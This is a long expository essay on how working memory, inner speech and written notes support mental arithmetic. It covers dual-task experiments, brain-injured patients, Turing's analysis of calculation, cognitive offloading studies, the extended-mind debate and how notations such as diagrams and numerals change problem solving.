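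The types of error suggest that talking made people lose digits of the problem, not only the carry. With the brief display, only 23% of errors were forgotten carries, and nearly 60% did not fit any of the three patterns that Furst and Hitch looked for (forgotten carries, unnecessary carries, and digits copied from the problem into the answer). People who have lost some of the problem would be expected to make a wider variety of mistakes. When the numbers stayed visible in a later experiment, about half of the errors were forgotten carries, though that experiment used a different distracting task, so the comparison is loose.

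The visible group had to remember only the carry. They could see the problem, and because they wrote the units first, they could record each answer digit as soon as they had it. That puts them in the cell of the earlier table that has no waits. Their results show that people can do without the inner voice when they don't need to hold digits, but not what would happen if someone could see the problem and had to keep the answer digits in their head until the end.

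### Remembering to carry

In their second experiment, Furst and Hitch used a harder task to find out what carrying requires. They gave 24 students a letter and a day of the week, such as "C, Thursday", and had them continue both sequences in alternation ("D, Friday, E, Saturday") while adding numbers that stayed on the screen. For other sums, the students repeated "the" at the same pace, one response every 1.2 seconds. Both tasks occupied the voice, but only the alternating task also required them to switch between two sequences and remember their place in each.

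Again the figures are percentages of wrong answers:

| While adding visible numbers | No carry | One carry | Two carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Saying "the" | 0 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Alternating letters and days | 1.0 | 30.2 | 44.8 |

The alternating task made the students much less accurate, but almost only on sums with a carry. It also slowed them from about six seconds per sum to about 15. Carrying, in turn, made the alternating task harder. The students got 10.5% of their letters and days wrong during sums without a carry, 19.6% with one carry and 24.7% with two.

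Sums with carries take longer, so people might have made more mistakes because they were getting tired of alternating. A third experiment, with another 24 students, ruled this out fairly convincingly. When they recited the letters and days without arithmetic, their error rate stayed between about 10% and 14%, whether they recited for 15 seconds or a minute. With arithmetic, it rose from 15.6% for sums without a carry to 33.7% for sums with two.

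Furst and Hitch's preferred explanation is that a carry interrupts a well-practised routine. After finishing one column, a person is ready to add the next two digits, and has to hold back that habit long enough to include the carry. Failing to hold it back would mean leaving out the carry. This would explain why forgetting a carry was the most common error, making up 51% of errors in the second experiment and 57% in the third, while unnecessary carries made up only about 10%.

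Furst and Hitch also considered an explanation based on memory. A person may set up a mental flag to show that a carry is due. When only two numbers are added, any carry is 1, so the flag would be enough to record it. But such flags may be easy to lose. The alternating task also needs two markers, one for the place in the alphabet and one for the day, and perhaps people can keep track of only a few markers at once. On this explanation, the executive would hold state as well as control the steps. Furst and Hitch thought that only further experiments could decide between the two explanations, though they preferred the first because other research on attention supports it.

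The loop may also play a small part in carrying. When the numbers were visible, saying "the" raised the overall error rate from 4.6% to 8.0%. This increase just missed significance, and all of it was in sums with a carry. Furst and Hitch speculated that people might use the inner voice to store the amount they are carrying. Their experiments were badly suited to testing this because the amount was always 1, so anyone who remembered that there was a carry didn't need to remember its size.

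Imbo and her colleagues varied the value that people had to carry. In 175 + 261 + 182, for example, the tens add up to 21, so the person has to carry a 2 to the hundreds. In their first experiment, people took longer to carry a 2 than a 1, and suppression increased this difference. In the second, people made more errors as the carried value went up, and suppression made this increase steeper. Suppression also did more harm to sums with more carries, which earlier studies had failed to show clearly.

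This supports Furst and Hitch's suggestion, but it isn't obvious why a 3 should be harder to rehearse than a 1, since both are single short words. Imbo and colleagues mention that larger carries may involve more counting steps, and people often count with the inner voice. If so, suppression may have interfered with adding the carry as well as storing it. They also suggest that people may confuse the carry in one problem with the carry from the previous one, and that the loop helps prevent this. That would be a storage effect, though it would depend on doing many similar sums in a row.

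The results for other operations are mixed. Suppression increased errors in subtraction, and in one of two experiments it did more harm when people had to borrow more often. It had no effect on multiplication problems such as 32 × 8, even when the carries were large. An executive task also did no more harm to multiplications with two carries than to those with one. Imbo and colleagues call it implausible that carrying in multiplication needs no working memory, as these results would imply if taken literally. They think the problems were too easy and that many Western Europeans have had intensive practice in memorising multiplications.

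### Two patients who could still add

Furst and Hitch mention one exception to the general finding that working memory supports calculation, a study by Butterworth, Cipolotti and Warrington (1996). Their patient, MRF, had a digit span of three and quickly forgot single digits and letters during a distracting task. Yet he solved spoken sums such as 173 + 68 normally, and he could listen to a series of digits and add each one to the digit before it. Butterworth and colleagues argued that Baddeley and Hitch's account of what working memory does would have to change.

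The sum 173 + 68 has five digits, more than MRF could repeat back, but he may not have needed to hold all five at once. English speakers say the tens of 68 before the units, so he could have gone from 173 to 233 on hearing "sixty" and to 241 on hearing "eight", with only one three-digit number in memory at any time. The column method starts with the units, which are spoken last, so he would have had to wait for them. Telling him whether to add or subtract only after he had heard both numbers would have stopped him from starting early, and might have shown how much he depended on it.

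MRF forgot even single digits when he was distracted, and adding 60 is presumably distracting, which counts against this explanation. But the distracting task in a forgetting test is unrelated to the item being remembered, whereas someone keeping a running total attends to the remembered number at every step. MRF may also have remembered 173 as an amount and not as the names of three digits. A digit span test would measure this ability poorly, since its digits don't form a meaningful quantity.

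Puvanendran, Dowker and Demeyere, in *Compensating arithmetic ability with derived fact strategies in Broca's aphasia*, describe a patient with an even smaller span. RR, a 32-year-old former business analyst, had severe difficulty speaking after a stroke. He could reproduce only two digits after seeing them and one after hearing them, and he said he had no "internal speech". He scored in the 95th centile on a test of non-verbal reasoning.

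RR and 16 healthy adults of similar age and education solved multi-digit problems in all four operations. Each problem appeared below a completed calculation, which sometimes provided a short cut. For example, knowing that 21 + 53 = 74 makes it easy to work out 31 + 53. RR was less accurate than the others only in multiplication. On addition problems, he was as quick as they were when he could use the short cut, but slower when he couldn't. Puvanendran and colleagues concluded that multi-digit arithmetic doesn't require a phonological loop.

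That conclusion is reasonable for problems that a person can see, and RR's problems stayed on the screen while he worked. Furst and Hitch's students could also manage visible problems with the inner voice occupied. But RR had slightly more to remember than they did. When he had an answer, he pressed a key, the screen went blank, and he typed the whole answer. So for a two-digit sum he had to remember the units digit while he added the tens, and then both digits until he had typed them. This is evidence that someone can hold a short interim result without inner speech, though two digits were within his span for numbers he had seen. Products such as 171 exceeded that span, which may have contributed to his trouble with multiplication. He also seemed unable to recall multiplication facts directly, and said he used various strategies instead.

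Neither patient shows that people normally add without the inner voice. RR was tested 18 months after his stroke and had had time to find other methods, while a student saying "the" had only a few practice sums in which to adapt. Both kinds of result make sense if people can usually work around the loss of inner speech given enough time. The student experiments show how people do sums when they have a choice of stores, and the patients show that at least some of the work can be done using stores other than inner speech.

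### Where the reviews agree

Later reviews mostly support the view that the loop stores temporary information and the executive controls the steps, with some overlap in carrying. In the studies that Imbo and colleagues reviewed, loading the executive usually impaired performance more than suppression did. It tended to slow people down, while suppression tended to make them less accurate. The number of carries depended somewhat more on the executive and the size of the carry somewhat more on the loop, but Imbo and colleagues did not find these differences in every experiment. They concluded that the loop and the executive contribute in parallel.

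It also matters whether a person calculates an answer or already knows it. *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* (Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg, 2014) cites an experiment by Imbo and Vandierendonck (2007) in which people solved single-digit problems while remembering and repeating strings of letters. The letters interfered with counting and with splitting a sum into easier parts (7 + 3 + 3 instead of 7 + 6), but not with recalling the answer. We would expect this if the loop holds interim results, because a person who already knows that 7 + 6 is 13 doesn't produce any.

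The same distinction helps explain why carrying is hard. DeStefano and LeFevre (2004), in *The role of working memory in mental arithmetic*, reviewed research on problems ranging from 3 + 4 to 345 + 29. According to Imbo and colleagues, DeStefano and LeFevre noted that no study had found a second task to disrupt simple sums that go past ten, such as 9 + 4, more than sums that don't, such as 6 + 3. So the executive probably isn't needed to retrieve larger answers. It becomes important when the person has to carry the 1 from 13 into the next step of a longer calculation.

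People may hold some of the digits as images. Hubber and colleagues cite Trbovich and LeFevre (2003), who found that when problems were set out in columns, remembering a visual pattern interfered with solving them more than remembering sounds did. Furst and Hitch also used columns, so some of their students may have remembered the numbers partly by picturing them. In Noël and colleagues' 2001 study, by contrast, numbers that sounded alike interfered with addition but numbers that looked alike did not. Hubber and colleagues tested visual memory by having people add while following a red square from box to box on a screen. This slowed people down whichever strategy they used, and a second experiment suggested that this was mainly because of the task's general demand on attention. They concluded that adults keep some visual or spatial information in mind when they add, but that this matters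 much less than executive control.

In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (2024), Hitch still gives mental arithmetic as an example of a task in which short-term stores can hold temporary information. But he thinks their main function is to link fast streams of perception and movement, such as speech, to mental representations that change more slowly. If he is right, people doing sums are using a system that exists mainly for other purposes, and it would be less surprising that someone who has lost it can still find a way to add.

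## What changes when intermediate results are written down?

Somebody who writes out a sum no longer has to remember most of its digits, but still has to know how to add them and where to look next. In columns, with the carries pencilled along the top, 367 + 258 ends up like this:

```
  1 1
  3 6 7
+ 2 5 8
-------
  6 2 5
```

Each mark takes something different out of memory:

| Mark | When the person writes it | What they no longer have to remember |
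|---|---|---|
| 367 and 258 | Before starting | The digits still to be added |
| 1 above the tens | After adding the units | The carry into the tens |
| 5 | After adding the units | The last digit of the answer, until the end |
| 1 above the hundreds | After adding the tens | The carry into the hundreds |
| 2 | After adding the tens | The middle digit of the answer, until the end |
| 6 | After adding the hundreds | The first digit, if something interrupts them before they give the answer |

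The digits of the problem are the largest part of the memory load, and Hitch found that having them in view reduces errors. But the person still has to know that 7 and 8 make 15, and that the 5 goes underneath and the 1 goes above the next column. They also have to remember some results briefly. After adding 6 and 5, they must keep the 11 in mind while they look up at the carried 1, and then keep the 12 in mind until they have written both digits.

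The paper helps people keep their place, because a column with no answer digit is unfinished. How well this works depends on the order in which they write the digits. Suppose the telephone rings when they have written only one digit of 15. If they wrote the 5 first, the units column looks finished, and they may go on to the tens without the carry and get 615. If they wrote the carried 1 first, the space under the units is still empty, so they will add 7 and 8 again, losing only a few seconds.

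### Turing's forgetful worker

Alan Turing worked out how much a person doing a calculation would have to write down to be able to resume after any interruption. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), he wanted to know which numbers a machine could calculate, and he began with what people do when they calculate on paper. He imagined paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and simplified it to a single long strip of squares.

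The symbols Turing's worker is looking at and his "state of mind" together determine whether he changes a symbol or looks at a different square, and what his next state of mind will be. Turing assumed that a person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether two long rows of nines are the same length. He also assumed that the number of states of mind is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.

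Turing argued that this limit on states of mind is not a serious restriction, because a person can write more symbols instead of getting into a more complicated state of mind. For example, someone doing addition who doesn't write down the carry needs two states of mind at the start of a column, one for "nothing carried" and one for "1 carried". If the column contains 6 and 5, they write 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. If they write down the carry, one state of mind is enough for both cases, because the 1 is among the digits they can see.

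Turing then found a way to do without the state of mind altogether. A worker can always stop, go away and forget all about the calculation, provided that he leaves a note explaining how to continue. So Turing imagined a worker who never does more than one step at a sitting. The note has to contain enough for him to carry out one step and write the next note. Turing's own steps were very small, with at most one symbol changed in each, but the idea is the same if the worker does a whole column at a time:

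| Sitting | Note he finds | Answer digits on the paper | Digit he writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the units. Nothing carried. | none | 5 |
| 2 | Add the tens. 1 carried. | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Add the hundreds. 1 carried. | 2 5 | 6 |
| 4 | Finished. Read out the answer. | 6 2 5 | none |

At the end of each sitting he replaces the note with the one in the next row. Let P be everything on the calculation paper, N the note, and F the rules that the worker follows. Then

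(Pₜ₊₁, Nₜ₊₁) = F(Pₜ, Nₜ)

where t counts the sittings. Nothing else appears on the right-hand side, and in particular nothing that the worker remembers from earlier sittings. The paper and the note together are therefore a complete state, and Turing called the two written out in a row the "state formula". A different worker who knew the same rules could take over at any point and get the same answer.

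The worker needs both the note and the paper at the second sitting. The note doesn't contain the digits to be added, and without it he would have to add 7 and 8 again to find out whether there was a carry. The carry can be recorded in either place. If he had pencilled it above the tens, the note would only need to contain the instruction to add the next column.

Turing's worker forgets how far he has got, but he keeps the rules F in his head throughout. They include the addition facts, the school method and the ability to read the notes, and he needs them at every sitting. They can stay in his head because they never change during the calculation.

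Turing admitted that such arguments are ultimately appeals to intuition, and he didn't study people calculating. He worked out what a person would have to write down if they remembered nothing about their progress. Real people remember some of it, and they make mistakes when they copy and read.

### Writing down letters

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using a physical action, such as writing, to reduce the mental demands of a task. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* (Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021) cites Cary and Carlson (2001) among the studies in which offloading made arithmetic more efficient. Several groups have also run an experiment with letters instead of sums, so that people have something to store but nothing to calculate.

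Risko and Dunn (2015) had participants listen to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters and then report them in order. In one block of trials, participants could write the letters down as they heard them, and in the other they had to rely on memory. They wrote more often when the lists were longer, and writing helped at every length except two letters.

Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, repeated the experiment with 114 students, who heard about one letter a second and did 30 trials in each block. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was in the right place. Morrison and Richmond compared the trials on which students chose to write with the block in which they couldn't. Writing helped with six, eight and ten letters and made no difference with four. With two letters, students did slightly worse when they wrote, though this result is uncertain because only 39 of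 them ever wrote down a two-letter list. Morrison and Richmond suggest that writing takes a little attention away from listening. With long lists, the benefit of writing would far outweigh this distraction.

Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, tested 158 students and found a very large benefit for long lists:

| Letters in the list | Accuracy when they could write | Accuracy from memory alone |
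|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 85% | 35% |
| 8 | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 68% | 1% |

These figures are presumably proportions of complete lists. Chiappe and colleagues describe them as proportions of letters, but anyone who has just heard ten letters can report more than 1% of them. The students always did the block without paper second, when they may have been tired. But Morrison and Richmond varied the order and also found that paper helped more with longer lists, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main reason.

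More surprisingly, people who had a pencil still made many mistakes. When Chiappe and colleagues gave students lists of ten letters, the students wrote letters down in about 97% of the trials and still got almost a third of the lists wrong. According to Morrison and Richmond, Risko and Dunn found that participants had copied the letters wrongly or incompletely in about two-thirds of such errors and had misreported a correct copy in about a third. When the copy was wrong, people reported what they had written only about half the time, so they were not simply reading from the page.

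Some of the copying errors may have been mishearings, since letters such as B, P and T sound alike. The speed of the task probably mattered too. *Writing, Reading, and Listening Differentially Overload Working Memory Performance* describes research in which writing while listening made it harder to remember what was said, apparently because people use working memory to plan, produce and check what they write. Someone doing a sum can write at their own pace and should copy more accurately. But if they write 367 as 376, the mistake will still be there at every later step, and they have less reason to notice it than if they were also trying to remember the number.

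### The cost of looking back

Looking at a written digit again takes time. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) studied how people respond when looking back becomes slower. In the study, 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They could switch between the original and their copy as often as they liked, but couldn't see both at once. For half of them, the original took two seconds to appear.

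Nobody wrote anything down in this task, but the original did the job of a note, because the students could consult it again instead of remembering it. These are the averages per arrangement:

| | No delay | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the original | 3.61 | 2.31 |
| Pictures copied correctly after the first look | 5.45 | 7.22 |
| Time taken, not counting the delays | 49.3 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
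| Pictures wrong in the finished copy | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Pictures put in the right place in a later memory test | 5.91 | 7.07 |

A delay of two seconds was enough to make people rely more on memory. Those who could look back immediately worked faster but no more accurately, since both groups made very few errors. They also remembered less in a later surprise test. Looking back at a written sum takes much less than two seconds, so people probably check the problem's digits repeatedly and remember very few of them.

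The students with the delay might have remembered more because they spent the two seconds rehearsing. Grinschgl and colleagues used a statistical analysis to argue that the number of looks mattered more than the delay itself. The analysis is not conclusive, because people with good memories would need fewer looks and would also do better on the test.

Another of their experiments dealt with this problem by controlling the number of looks directly. Half of a new group of 172 students could copy only one picture after each look, while the others chose how many to copy. Among students who didn't know about the memory test, those restricted to one picture later put 1.84 of 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 4.69 for those with a free choice. Among students who did know, the figures were 4.18 and 5.18, and the difference was no longer reliable. The restricted students who expected a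 test also took about ten seconds longer over each arrangement than those who didn't, presumably because they were memorising the pictures.

So people can still remember what they offload, but they mostly seem to make no effort to store what they don't expect to need. *Offloading Information to an External Store* found something similar with written word lists. People who were relying on their lists recalled fewer of the words than people who knew they would have to do without them, and also recalled more words that had not been on the list.

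This matters to someone who is trying to learn, but much less to someone who only needs a carry for the next column.

### Deciding when to write

Writing something down is worthwhile if it improves the chance of being right by enough to justify the effort. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) expressed this as a calculation in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*. In their first experiment, 27 people learned lists of 40 word pairs and could save up to half of each list on a computer. They saved 75% of the difficult pairs, whose words were unrelated, and 15% of the easy ones.

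In the memory test that followed, a right answer gained 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half of the trials, people could pay 3 points for help, which gave them the first two letters of the missing word if they had saved the pair. Let p be the chance of answering correctly without help and h the amount by which the hint increases it. The expected scores are

without the hint: 20p − 20(1 − p)
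with the hint: 20(p + h) − 20(1 − p − h) − 3

The second is larger than the first by 40h − 3, so the hint is worth buying when h is more than 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points.

People don't know the exact value of h, so they have to judge it from how well they think they remember the word. In the model that best fitted the results, people expected a hint to help less when their memory of the word was stronger. In later experiments in the series, people reported how confident they were, and their answers predicted whether they used the saved information.

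By the same reasoning, people in the letter experiment had good reason to write down six letters, since having paper raised accuracy by 50 percentage points. But Chiappe and colleagues' students also wrote down four-letter lists more than a third of the time, though they had almost no reason to.

Habit seems to be part of the explanation. Among students who had practised on lists of six to ten letters, 24% went on to write on every trial, compared with 6% of those who had practised on lists of two to six. The first group didn't expect writing to take less effort, so they probably kept using a method that had worked, without deciding afresh each time.

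People may also trust their memories too little. Ball et al. (2022), in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory*, note that in experiments on reminders, participants generally underestimate how well they would do without them. According to earlier studies cited in *Intention offloading*, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, whatever their actual ability. The letter task seems to be different, because Risko and Dunn found that people overestimated their memory in it, especially for long lists.

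Chiappe and colleagues found no link between confidence and writing, but their question may not have isolated students' confidence in their memory. They asked students how accurate they expected to be on the trials with paper, so a student with a poor memory who planned to write everything down could reasonably have given a high rating.

There is only weak evidence that people with poorer memories write more down. Risko and Dunn found such a relationship, but Morrison and Richmond, with a larger sample, found none (the correlation was −0.01). Chiappe and colleagues found a reliable relationship only for lists of six letters. Memory ability may matter only for lists of intermediate length, since nearly everybody can remember two letters and needs paper for ten.

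People also don't seem to have a general tendency to offload. Meyerhoff and colleagues gave 65 students the picture-copying task with coloured squares and a task in which they could set reminders. Students who offloaded a lot in one task were not especially likely to do so in the other, although offloading was related to short-term memory in both tasks.

### Can a notebook be part of someone's memory?

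In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some external records are literally part of a person's memory. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers said the same of Otto, because the address in his notebook explains his behaviour just as Inga's memory explains hers. They saw no good reason to treat the address differently because it was outside his head.

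Clark and Chalmers did not think that every note counts as a belief. Otto, the man in their example, always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without question. A pencilled carry matters for only a few seconds, so it is a poor candidate for such a belief. But they also held that objects outside the head can be part of a thinking process while it is going on, and gave pen and paper in long multiplication as an example.

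Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that this confuses being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. A mathematician's pencil doesn't think that two and two make four just because the mathematician is using it. They also argued that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people agree on what they stand for. Human memory also has features that a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list.

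Clark answered that nobody was claiming the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. He also thought differences of detail were irrelevant. If some other creature remembered the middle of a list as well as the ends, we would still say it had a memory. The neuron comparison is a good answer to the argument about the pencil, but the argument about detail is harder to settle, because it depends on how alike two things must be to count as the same kind of thing. A psychologist studying recall may reasonably want a narrower category than a philosopher explaining why Otto went to 53rd Street.

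The experiments on offloading address one part of the dispute, how far people trust their records. Risko and Dunn's participants often departed from what they had written when their copy was wrong, so they didn't trust the page as Otto trusts his notebook. But *Offloading Memory* argues that people who store words in a computer file may be very vulnerable if somebody alters it, partly because they believe such files are reliable and partly because they remember too little to notice the change. That is closer to Otto's kind of trust. It also shows a risk of keeping information where others can change it, although misleading suggestions can alter ordinary memories too.

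Turing's analysis doesn't depend on who is right. His worker can't continue without the note, whether or not it is part of his memory.

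## What can a notation do besides store?

Turing's worker can lay out his notes however he likes, as long as they contain the right information and he can read them. For real people the layout matters more, because two ways of writing the same thing can require very different amounts of work. An external representation is a diagram, notation or arrangement of objects whose form helps people solve a problem. *Distributed Cognition* (2000), an article about how thinking depends on people's surroundings, argues that besides providing extra memory, the physical environment lets people use different mental processes.

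A good notation may help only by leaving people less to hold in mind. One way to test this is to imagine someone whose working memory could hold everything on the page. If the page would still make a problem easier for them, the notation must help with something besides storage.

In *The Power of Representation*, Norman describes a game that makes a good first test. Two players take turns to choose a digit from 1 to 9, and neither can take a digit that has already gone. The first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Player A has 8, 4 and 5, and player B has 2 and 3. What should B take next? Most people have to try several sums to find out, but it is easy if the digits are in a square:

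```
4 3 8
9 5 1
2 7 6
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three digits does. The game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses. A already has the 4 and 5 on the diagonal 4, 5, 6, so B must take the 6.

A larger working memory would help a player of the first version keep track of everyone's digits and the sums already tried, but the player would still have to do the sums. With the square, nobody has to add, because people can see whether three marks are in a line. Norman notes that the version with sums is easier for a computer program, since a program has to calculate whether the marks line up. The square's advantage therefore depends on human eyesight.

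### The same information in a list and in a diagram

Larkin and Simon (1987) defined this difference precisely in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a person could infer all the information in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is just as quick and easy from the other. The two versions of Norman's game are informationally but not computationally equivalent.

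Larkin and Simon's main example is a problem from physics. Two weights hang from a system of ropes and three pulleys, and the solver must find how heavy the second weight is, compared with the first, if everything is in balance. Larkin and Simon turned the description into a list of short statements, such as "W1 hangs from Rp", where W1 is a weight and Rp a rope. They also wrote four rules of physics for working on the list. If the first weight is 1, the solution takes seven steps:

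| Step | What the solver works out | Items checked in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first weight pulls on its rope with a force of 1 | 25 |
| 2 | The force is also 1 on the other side of the pulley | 7 |
| 3 | The rope holding up that pulley carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| 4 | This rope also carries 2 beyond the second pulley | 19 |
| 5 | It still carries 2 beyond the third pulley | 14 |
| 6 | The rope hanging from the third pulley carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
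| 7 | The second weight hangs from ropes carrying 1 and 4, so it weighs 5 | 31 |

That makes 138 checks, nearly all of them to find the right statements. The last step takes the most, because the solver has to go through the whole list to make sure that no third rope supports the weight. In a diagram, all the ropes attached to the weight meet at the weight. The solver follows a rope to the next pulley and never has more than two places to look. In three of the steps they might try the wrong rule first, but it fails at once. Both versions use the same physics and the same seven inferences.

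These figures come from a model rather than from measurements of people. The 138 depends on how Larkin and Simon assumed a solver would search the list, and the diagram's advantage depends on their assumption that moving attention to a neighbouring place takes very little effort. Still, everyone they had watched attempt the problem drew a sketch with pencil and paper.

The diagram helps partly by reducing how much people have to remember. Someone using the list has to remember the forces they have worked out while they look for the next statement, and a larger memory would make this easier. But somebody who knew the list by heart would still have to search it, because the number of checks depends on the order of the statements. They could avoid the search by remembering the problem as a picture. Larkin and Simon speculated that mental images work much like diagrams on paper, though with less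 detail. If so, a memory arranged by location would reduce searching in a way that extra room for the same list wouldn't.

Larkin and Simon's second example, from geometry, is harder to explain by memory. Two lines cross at a point between two parallel lines, and one of them cuts the other in half there. The solver has to prove that the two triangles formed by the lines are congruent (the same shape and size). The description gives no sides or angles for these triangles, but anybody who draws the four lines can see them. Larkin and Simon wrote a program that took 41 steps to derive such items from the description and added 78 items. The proof itself then took only five steps and added 10.

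A larger memory could hold the 78 items, but somebody would have to work them out first. Larkin and Simon assumed that people do this by eye with almost no effort. That assumption is reasonable for sides and triangles, which any educated adult can pick out, but people have to learn to see more specialised patterns. A chess expert notices an open file, a column of empty squares leading towards the opponent, where a beginner may notice only separate empty squares. Similarly, students who haven't learned to draw conclusions about forces from a diagram may get nothing from drawing one.

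### Multiplying with Arabic and Roman numerals

The numerals 73 and LXXIII stand for the same number, but Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, take it as obvious that 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII. In *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), they analysed number systems at four levels: the dimensions a system uses, how it represents each dimension, its base and its symbols. The first two levels are enough to show how the numerals differ here. In an Arabic numeral, a digit's shape gives an amount and its position gives the size of the unit, so the 7 in 73 means seven tens. In a Roman numeral, a symbol's shape gives the size of the unit, and repeating the symbol shows the amount.

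In Arabic numerals, the usual school method looks like this:

```
    7 3
  × 2 7
-------
  5 1 1
1 4 6 0
-------
1 9 7 1
```

The person needs only four multiplication facts: 7 × 3, 7 × 7, 2 × 3 and 2 × 7. The last stands for 20 × 70, which is 1,400, but they only have to recall that 2 × 7 is 14 and write it in the right place, because the position of the digits accounts for the two missing zeros. The columns then show which digits to add. The person still has to recall the facts and deal with the carry from 7 × 3 = 21.

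With Roman numerals, one method is to multiply LXXIII by each symbol of XXVII in turn:

| Multiply LXXIII by | Result |
|---|---|
| X | DCCXXX |
| X | DCCXXX |
| V | CCLLLVVV |
| I | LXXIII |
| I | LXXIII |

Putting the results together gives 32 symbols:

DD CCCCCC LLLLL XXXXXXXXXX VVV IIIIII

The person then trades small symbols for larger ones, starting from the right. Five I's make a V, two V's make an X, five X's make an L, and so on. After ten trades, the answer is MDCCCCLXXI, more commonly written MCMLXXI.

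To multiply in Roman numerals, a person has to know separately that X times L is D and that X times X is C. In Arabic numerals, they can reuse a single fact, such as 2 × 7, for tens and hundreds. But adding is easier in Roman numerals because it needs no addition facts. To add II and III, a person only has to write the symbols side by side. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) argues from models of both systems that they are computationally similar, with trade-offs of this kind between the notation and the method. That claim is controversial, and asking modern readers which system is easier wouldn't settle it, since they have had years of practice with Arabic numerals and almost none with Roman ones.

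A large enough working memory would let someone do either calculation in their head, but it wouldn't reduce the 32 symbols or the ten trades. In this case, Arabic numerals save steps through the method people use with them, and they save the same steps on paper and in the head. Someone who multiplies 73 by 27 with their eyes shut can still treat 20 × 70 as 2 × 7 and then put the answer in the right place.

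### Rules built into the objects

Objects can also limit what a person is able to do. Zhang and Norman studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move objects of different sizes between three places. In their version there were three objects and three main rules:

1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move an object only if it is the largest in its present place.

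Eighteen students played three forms of the game, each presented as a task for a waiter or waitress. In one, they moved oranges between plates and had to remember all three rules. In another, they moved rings between poles with the largest ring on top. They couldn't take a ring from underneath another, so nobody had to tell them the third rule. In the last, they stacked full cups of coffee. Putting a smaller cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee, so the second rule was built in as well.

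Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment:

| Objects | Rules to remember | Time | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 seconds | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings | 2 | 83.0 seconds | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee cups | 1 | 53.9 seconds | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The shortest solution took seven moves. The oranges were reliably harder than the coffee cups on all three measures, but the difference between the rings and the cups could have been due to chance.

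All the errors broke rules that the students had to remember. This is hardly surprising for the rings, since nobody can pull a ring through the one above it. The result for the coffee is more interesting, because a student could have spilled it. Zhang and Norman acknowledge that the second rule was built into the cups only for people who know that waiters shouldn't spill coffee in front of customers. Few students could state the built-in rules afterwards, so they had apparently followed them without storing them as rules.

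Much of this is probably memory relief. Zhang and Norman suggest that students who had to remember the rules had less working memory left for planning. With more working memory, they might have managed the oranges almost as well as the cups. But Zhang and Norman also point out that people can check a built-in rule by looking, while they have to think about a memorised one before each move. The cups may also have helped students find a good strategy, which is to get the smallest object into its final place first. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with cups, 11 of 18 with oranges and 10 of 18 with rings, but these numbers are too small to be good evidence.

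Memory load alone doesn't explain another result. Zhang and Norman gave 24 students versions with between one and four rules to memorise. The fourth rule said that the smallest and largest objects could not share a place unless the medium one was there too. According to Zhang's figures, students with three rules made 2.7 times as many moves as needed, and those with four made only 1.8 times as many. The extra rule gave them more to remember, but it also left fewer wrong moves to choose from. When another 24 students played with all the rules except the first built into the objects, going from three rules to four did not reduce the number of moves.

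Zhang and Norman's last experiment is the best test of the memory account, because the 36 students had to memorise all three rules in every version. The versions differed in how students could tell which object counted as larger and which of the three places it was in. Some used cylinders with three coloured sides, and turning a cylinder from red to green was equivalent to moving a ring to another pole. The cylinders could differ in size or be stacked on a rod, with the top one counting as the largest. In other versions, students had to remember that red counted as larger than green, and green than yellow.

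Students did not do reliably worse with colours than with sizes, although only the colours had an order to remember and should have been the hardest if memory were all that mattered. Students were also reliably faster and made fewer errors when position showed which object was larger than when size did, even though both were in plain view. Zhang and Norman suggest a possible but unproven reason, by analogy with research on perception. People seem to use an object's location to connect its other visible properties, such as colour and shape, so they may save a step when location is already one of the properties they need.

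The weak effect of colour is less informative than the strong effect of position, because the order of three colours is very easy to remember. A longer order might have made the colour versions harder.

### Moving things to find something out

In these puzzles, every move brought a student closer to the goal or further from it, but people also move things for a different reason. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and slides falling shapes to make complete rows. They argued that players turn or slide some pieces to make a decision easier, not to carry out one they have already made. They called such actions epistemic, and called actions that bring the player closer to the goal pragmatic.

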